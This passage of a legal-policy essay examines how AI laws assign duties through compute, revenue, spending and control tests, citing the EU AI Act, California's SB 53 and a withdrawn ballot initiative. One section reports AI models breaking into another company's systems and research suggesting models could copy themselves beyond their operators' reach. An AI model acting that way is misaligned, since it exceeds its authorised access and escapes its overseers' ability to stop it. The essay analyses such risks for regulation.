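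The person running the copy may have no duties under the Act either, because its definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use. Someone who uses a downloaded model at home to plan an attack breaks criminal law, but they had no safety duty beforehand.

The usual answer is to impose the duty at release, the last moment when the developer has control. Before publishing the parameters, the developer would have to test the model as strangers could modify it, with its safeguards removed and some further training added. A compute threshold still identifies the right company at that stage. The EU partly takes this approach. It exempts open-source providers from some paperwork, on the grounds that open models help research and already disclose a good deal, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

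A test before release cannot cover what people discover afterwards. A new fine-tuning method, for example, might give an old model an ability that nobody could have found in it. Release duties would also burden developers for what strangers do with their work, and some would stop sharing it. Both objections are fair, but they support a higher threshold for these duties more than having none, because there is no later opportunity to impose them.

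Licence terms give developers only limited control over how their models are used. The Commission accepts that a free and open-source licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. Such a term lets the developer sue a careless company, but it won't stop a criminal. Cloud companies have more control because large models need rented machines, which their owners can switch off. The Commission does not treat a website that only hosts a model for download as the provider. A duty on companies that run models for others would restore some ability to monitor use and stop it, except for models small enough to run on a laptop.

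### Control split by contract

Suppose a software company sells a general-purpose chatbot and writes in its instructions that customers must not use it for hiring. A retailer uses it to rank job applicants. Because this changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes the retailer its provider. The retailer must then carry out a risk assessment, prepare technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, even though it cannot inspect the system's internals.

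The original provider must normally help with information and technical access. But Article 25 releases it from handing over the documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the instructions therefore moves the duties to the customer and removes the provider's obligation to explain its product, even though the provider keeps the power to change the model.

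Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that has clearly excluded the EU market is not the provider of its model there. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the provider.

One argument for this arrangement is that the retailer ignored a plain instruction and was the only one who knew that the chatbot would be ranking people. Another is that a supplier that had to prepare for every forbidden use would either charge for it or refuse to sell. But the arrangement is harsher on small customers, who may not have read the instructions, and more convenient for suppliers that know what their customers are doing. A regulator could deal with such suppliers by looking at their conduct as well as their documents, as courts have done in other fields. If a supplier trains its salespeople to pitch the chatbot to recruiters,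 its sales material should count against the exclusion, and the Act's definition of purpose allows that.

Regulators can also dictate some contract terms. Reed and colleagues describe British financial rules under which a bank that outsources work must make its supplier disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and open its premises and data to inspection. Suppliers responded by offering standard terms for financial customers. The UK has gone further with the largest suppliers by letting the Treasury designate firms whose failure could threaten the financial system, which puts them under direct supervision. Neither method suits a clinic or a small retailer, which has little bargaining power and no regulator setting its contract terms.

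### A system that its operator cannot stop

A duty to suspend an AI system assumes that someone is able to suspend it. Chin and colleagues observe that intervention can fail even when the off switch works, because it comes too late or in the wrong place. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the harm had reached another company's computers. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research published in October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If they can, stopping the original would leave the copies running.

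A simple control test, which assigns duties to whoever controls an AI system, gives an absurd result when nobody controls it. Nobody would have any duties, and a company could end its responsibility by losing control of its system.

The law can avoid this by treating the loss of control as the breach. California has taken that position in *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety. The allegations concern what the company did while it could still choose its safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it took the precautions a careful developer would have taken at the time. A court would then have to decide what those were, with few earlier cases to guide it.

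Blycha and colleagues also want a way to act after control is lost, so they propose a public registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, and urge organisations to deal only with registered agents. Revoking an agent's registration would shut it out of banks, shops and other systems even if nobody could reach the machine it ran on. This would work against an agent that needs to trade with law-abiding companies, but would do little against one that steals passwords. They list participants outside the scheme among its limits.

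A statute can also make responsibility continue until somebody else takes it over. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act does this for cars by requiring every authorised vehicle to have a named company responsible for it at all times. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the last company with the power to stop a system would remain responsible for it, including for the cost of tracking down copies, until another company accepted the role. This would give developers a strong reason to rehearse shutdowns.

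## Company-level triggers and laws that combine tests

A company-level trigger applies a law's duties to a developer once its revenue, its spending or the money it has raised reaches a set amount, whatever its models can do. Some drafters would use this test instead of one based on control, because a company's accounts are easier to check. To work out who can change or stop an AI system, a regulator needs contracts, permission lists and sometimes a court.

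### A billion dollars a year

In a July 2025 paper, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, and Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after writing it, argued for placing frontier AI duties on large developers as companies. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That covers work on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they suggest that a legislature could instead count only spending on computing.

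They argue in part that compute thresholds quickly become outdated. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and from using more compute on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Companies change more slowly than their models. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and legislators without technical training can understand these firms' spending more easily than their training methods.

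The argument for company-level triggers is stronger for dangers that no single model contains. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens, and a much weaker model trained on unpublished biological data. A regulator who tested each one separately might pass both, even though the agent could consult the weaker model. A developer might also fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Testing models does not address either failure, but a duty on the company can cover how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

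Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model needs a rule about which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that large developers report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities they have found in anything they are training, storing or offering, and report major decisions in between. They are also wary of regulating AI by how it is used. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

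Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their precedent. American regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, because a lapse inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators approve products one at a time, which works because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. A system with hundreds of millions of users faces constantly changing attacks, and its safety depends on how well the company monitors it.

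The comparison with banking works for a model that stays on its developer's servers. An open-weight model is more like a pill. The developer can't change the copies after release, so testing the model beforehand matters more than supervising the firm afterwards. Banking is also a doubtful precedent for exempting small firms, because American regulators examine small banks too, and a bank's size mostly affects how strict they are.

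### Ways around a spending limit

A company that spends $1.8 billion a year on research could split it equally between two subsidiaries, and neither would reach $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already look through such arrangements, for example with the control tests in banking law, and that an evasive restructuring would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. They are probably right about today's leading developers. But the cases over the Texas bank and the Muskegon chemical plant lasted years, and a drafter can prevent the problem more easily in the statute. SB 53 does this for revenue by counting developers together with their affiliates (DLA Piper, 2025).

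Spin-offs are harder to handle. Suppose forty researchers leave a large developer, license its latest model and raise $300 million from some of the same investors. If nobody controls both firms, the new one is not an affiliate, and it spends far less than $1 billion. The Federal Reserve's presumptions about banks would help because they also cover business dealings and shared managers. An AI law could similarly presume that a firm belongs to a larger group if it builds on that group's unreleased models.

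Accounting choices can also affect whether a company crosses a spending threshold. Suppose a company buys $4 billion of chips for research and writes off the cost over five years. Its cash spending passes $1 billion in the year of purchase, but the yearly charge in its accounts is only $800 million, and the sample wording does not specify which figure counts. The company also decides which engineers' hours count as AI research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warns that a law can fail if each company decides for itself whether the law applies, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule.

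The limit would also miss some small companies with strong models. At about $110 million for 10^26 operations, $1 billion buys about 9 × 10^26 operations. A developer that spent little on anything else could therefore train a model with eight times California's compute threshold and stay under the limit.

Bommasani and colleagues raised a similar objection about three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper appeared. They cautioned against generic measures of company size because a small firm, such as China's DeepSeek, can build an influential and potentially risky model. By head count, even Anthropic and OpenAI can look small. Generic measures could also include huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending would exclude those companies but would still miss DeepSeek.

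Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many firms. They think regulators would still need to supervise the leading developers, because new kinds of danger appear there first, and they recommend spending heavily on defences for critical infrastructure. They admit that they have no "very good answer" to the remaining risk from everyone else.

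Size is also a loose proxy for control. A company that spends $1 billion a year on its own research can nearly always change, monitor and stop the models it is training, so a spending threshold places duties on a suitable company during development. The company loses that control over a model once it releases the weights. The company that funds a model may also not control its development. If an investor gives a laboratory $2 billion to develop a model and leaves the work to it, both have arguably spent the money on covered research, but only the laboratory can stop the training run.

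### Revenue limits in state law

The American frontier laws set conditions on company size as well as compute. SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both set the size condition at $500 million in revenue, and a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would do the same, according to CSIS.

A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. They had advised against using compute alone and against customary measures of company size, but the law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Unlike a revenue threshold alone, this exempts a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales unless it trains a frontier model. But a small developer avoids the heavier duties however much compute it uses.

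Bommasani and colleagues also advise choosing a threshold that fits the law's aim. Revenue suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, so its revenue threshold serves a different purpose from the rest of the law.

Revenue is a poor test for young companies. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion on training in a year but has no revenue falls outside California's heavier tier, although it would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's limit. Because California's test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company whose sales surge in January keeps the lighter duties until the following January. The advantage of revenue is that accountants already audit it.

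Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, objects that the limit counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and the bill gave them a reason to license someone else's frontier model instead of building one. The post also mentions cliff effects, where firms limit their growth to stay under a threshold, and cites a French threshold of fifty employees. That seems a minor worry here, because a company approaching $500 million in sales is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid writing a safety framework.

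The post's best objection is that revenue has nothing to do with danger: "A 10^26-FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

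The argument for the revenue limit is practical. Safety paperwork is expensive, and, as *Out of Control* concedes, rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow protect those companies from competition. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, adds in its *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) that thresholds are imperfect in every field and governments use them anyway.

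Michigan's H.B. 4668 comes closer to a spending threshold. It would apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the drafters wanted to cover DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, though the work behind it seems to have cost much more. The bill would cover many firms that a $1 billion threshold would miss, but not a university that spends $6 million on a single model.

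### Ballot initiative 25-0034

In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, proposed a ballot measure that combined company size, capability and control. Under the amended text that Oldham filed with the California Attorney General in January, a "Frontier AI Company" had to do substantial frontier research in California, with either its main research site or at least 100 staff there. It also had to meet at least two of six tests of scale:

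- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
- a training run above 10^26 operations, or a figure set by a new commission
- more than 500 AI staff worldwide

Finally, the company had to "develop or maintain" what the measure called "Exclusive Operational Control" over systems that met a "Frontier Capability Threshold".

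The measure defined that threshold as the level "at which systems pose material risk" of harms ranging from job losses to dangerous concentrations of power. The commission would turn this definition into measurable criteria and review them at least once a year. Until then, a system could qualify by taking more than 10^26 operations to train, passing the licensing examinations for three of five professions, or working alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours. Exclusive operational control meant "control over model weights, training, modification, deployment configuration" and the ability to shut the system down. This definition corresponds fairly closely to the powers to change, configure and stop a system.

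Requiring two of six criteria made the test of scale hard to game. A company could keep every training run below 10^26 operations and still qualify on its valuation and revenue, and a laboratory with no sales could qualify on its valuation and the money it had raised. The measure also made affiliates that develop frontier AI jointly responsible, and companies could not escape it by restructuring if their combined operations met the definition.

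The word "exclusive" was a weakness in the measure. Developers often let a cloud company run their models. If that company can also reconfigure a model or switch it off, the developer could argue that its control is not exclusive. Officials could disregard deals made primarily to evade the measure, but most cloud contracts have an ordinary business purpose.

Some of the interim criteria were also out of date from the start. Companies would have had to notify the commission before a "Capability Expansion", a term that included a 20% improvement on any of four named benchmarks. Leading models already scored so close to full marks on all four that a gain of that size was impossible.

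No commission or court ever applied these definitions. Oldham needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies. On 26 February, Hackeling notified county election officials that Oldham had withdrawn the measure (*Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*, 2026).

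SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) retells an interview in which Oldham blamed "threats and intimidation", mainly from OpenAI. The company had asked the state's campaign watchdog to look into Oldham's connections, which included a stepsister who works at Anthropic. Anthropic denied any involvement and opposed the measure. Oldham said that chatbots had helped draft the measure and that it was only meant to raise awareness.

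### Four cases under four rules

The table applies four rules to four invented cases. The compute-plus-revenue rule is California's SB 53. The capability tier applies to anyone who trains or alters a model that tests show has a dangerous ability, and it applies before they use or release the model. The spending rule is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The control test applies to whoever can change, supervise or stop a system, with duties that match their power over it.

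| Case | Compute plus revenue | Capability tier | Company spending | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's model, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and used only in-house | Misses the model | Covers it if tests find a dangerous ability | Covers the developer | Covers the developer |
| Start-up that alters an open-weight model with strong hacking ability | No heavier duties, and lighter ones are in dispute | Covers the start-up if someone tests its version | Misses the start-up | Covers the start-up |
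| Hospital whose staff approve an agent's decisions without time to check them | Misses the hospital | Misses the hospital | Misses the hospital | Covers the hospital, or its staff if applied badly |
| Released weights hosted by strangers | Covers the original developer, at release | Covers the original developer, at release | Covers the original developer | Covers each host that officials can find |

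**The in-house model.** Suppose the developer has $5 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier model under SB 53. If the company has also trained a model above that threshold, it must publish a safety framework, but the framework need not cover the smaller model. Many notable models fall into this gap. According to CSIS, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26.

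A capability tier would cover the model if it turned out to be dangerous, provided the company tested it properly before staff began using it. The spending rule works best here because it gives the company duties before anyone knows what the model can do, including duties about how its own staff use it. The control test easily identifies the same company, but gives no reason to treat this model differently from the company's spam filter.

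Suppose a start-up has forty employees, earns $20 million a year in revenue and spends $30 million. It downloads an open-weight model that is already good at hacking and trains it further on records of successful break-ins. Its revenue exempts it from California's heavier duties. It may have the lighter ones, depending on whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward its total. It spends far less than any spending threshold. If a large frontier developer released an equally capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, that developer would have the full set of duties. The Center for Data Innovation criticises this kind of result, in which models with identical capabilities fall under different rules.

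The capability tier does apply to the start-up, but the original developer tested a different version, and the start-up has little reason to look for abilities that would bring it new duties. The control test shows that the start-up can retrain or withdraw its version, but not whether that version is dangerous. A law could therefore use the tier to decide whether duties apply and the control test to assign them to the start-up. Someone would still have to run the capability tests, and a two-person team could not afford much testing. A regulator could run a quick standard test itself on altered versions of models already known to be good at hacking.

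A hospital may use an agent, built on a large developer's model, to propose which patients to discharge. If the agent makes 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift, a nurse who does nothing else has two minutes to review each one. The hospital may have $2 billion in revenue, but it has not trained a model and spends almost nothing on AI research, so company-level triggers that require either would not cover it. The capability tier does not help, because a model can propose discharging the wrong patient without being able to hack a bank or design a virus. Some of these rules put duties on the developer, but the developer cannot hire more nurses to review the proposals.

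Only the control test covers the hospital, and it can still wrongly place the duty on the nurse, who presses the button and so controls the decision on paper. The duty belongs with the hospital, because it chose the agent's task, gave the agent access to patient records and decided how many nurses to put on the shift.

A law California passed in September 2026 requires licensed health workers to remain the decision makers in clinical settings (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). The governor's office described it as letting clinicians use their own professional judgement when AI tools play a part in care (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). This helps a nurse who disagrees with the agent, but a nurse with two minutes to decide may never find a reason to disagree. Requiring the hospital to allow enough time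 for each decision, or to test its staff with planted errors, would address this problem more directly.

Suppose a company with billions in revenue and research spending trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and strangers soon host hundreds of copies. The compute-plus-revenue and spending rules apply to the company, and so does the capability tier if testing shows a dangerous ability. These rules can require the company to test the model and publish the results before release, but they can do little about a danger that somebody discovers six months later. *Out of Control* recommended that SB 53 state that alterations by unconnected people create no new duties for the original developer, which seems fair, since the developer may not know about them.

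The control test puts duties on the hosts, who can delete their copies or block dangerous users. A commercial hosting company with an office and paying customers can do this when a regulator asks, but officials may never find a hobbyist running a copy at home in another country.

Oldham's initiative excluded openly released models from its duties but required an assessment before a company released a model openly. That puts the burden on the developer while it can still act, but commercial hosts have no duties under the measure once the weights are public. A drafter could require hosts to withdraw a model when a regulator notifies them that it is dangerous, without requiring each host to run its own tests.
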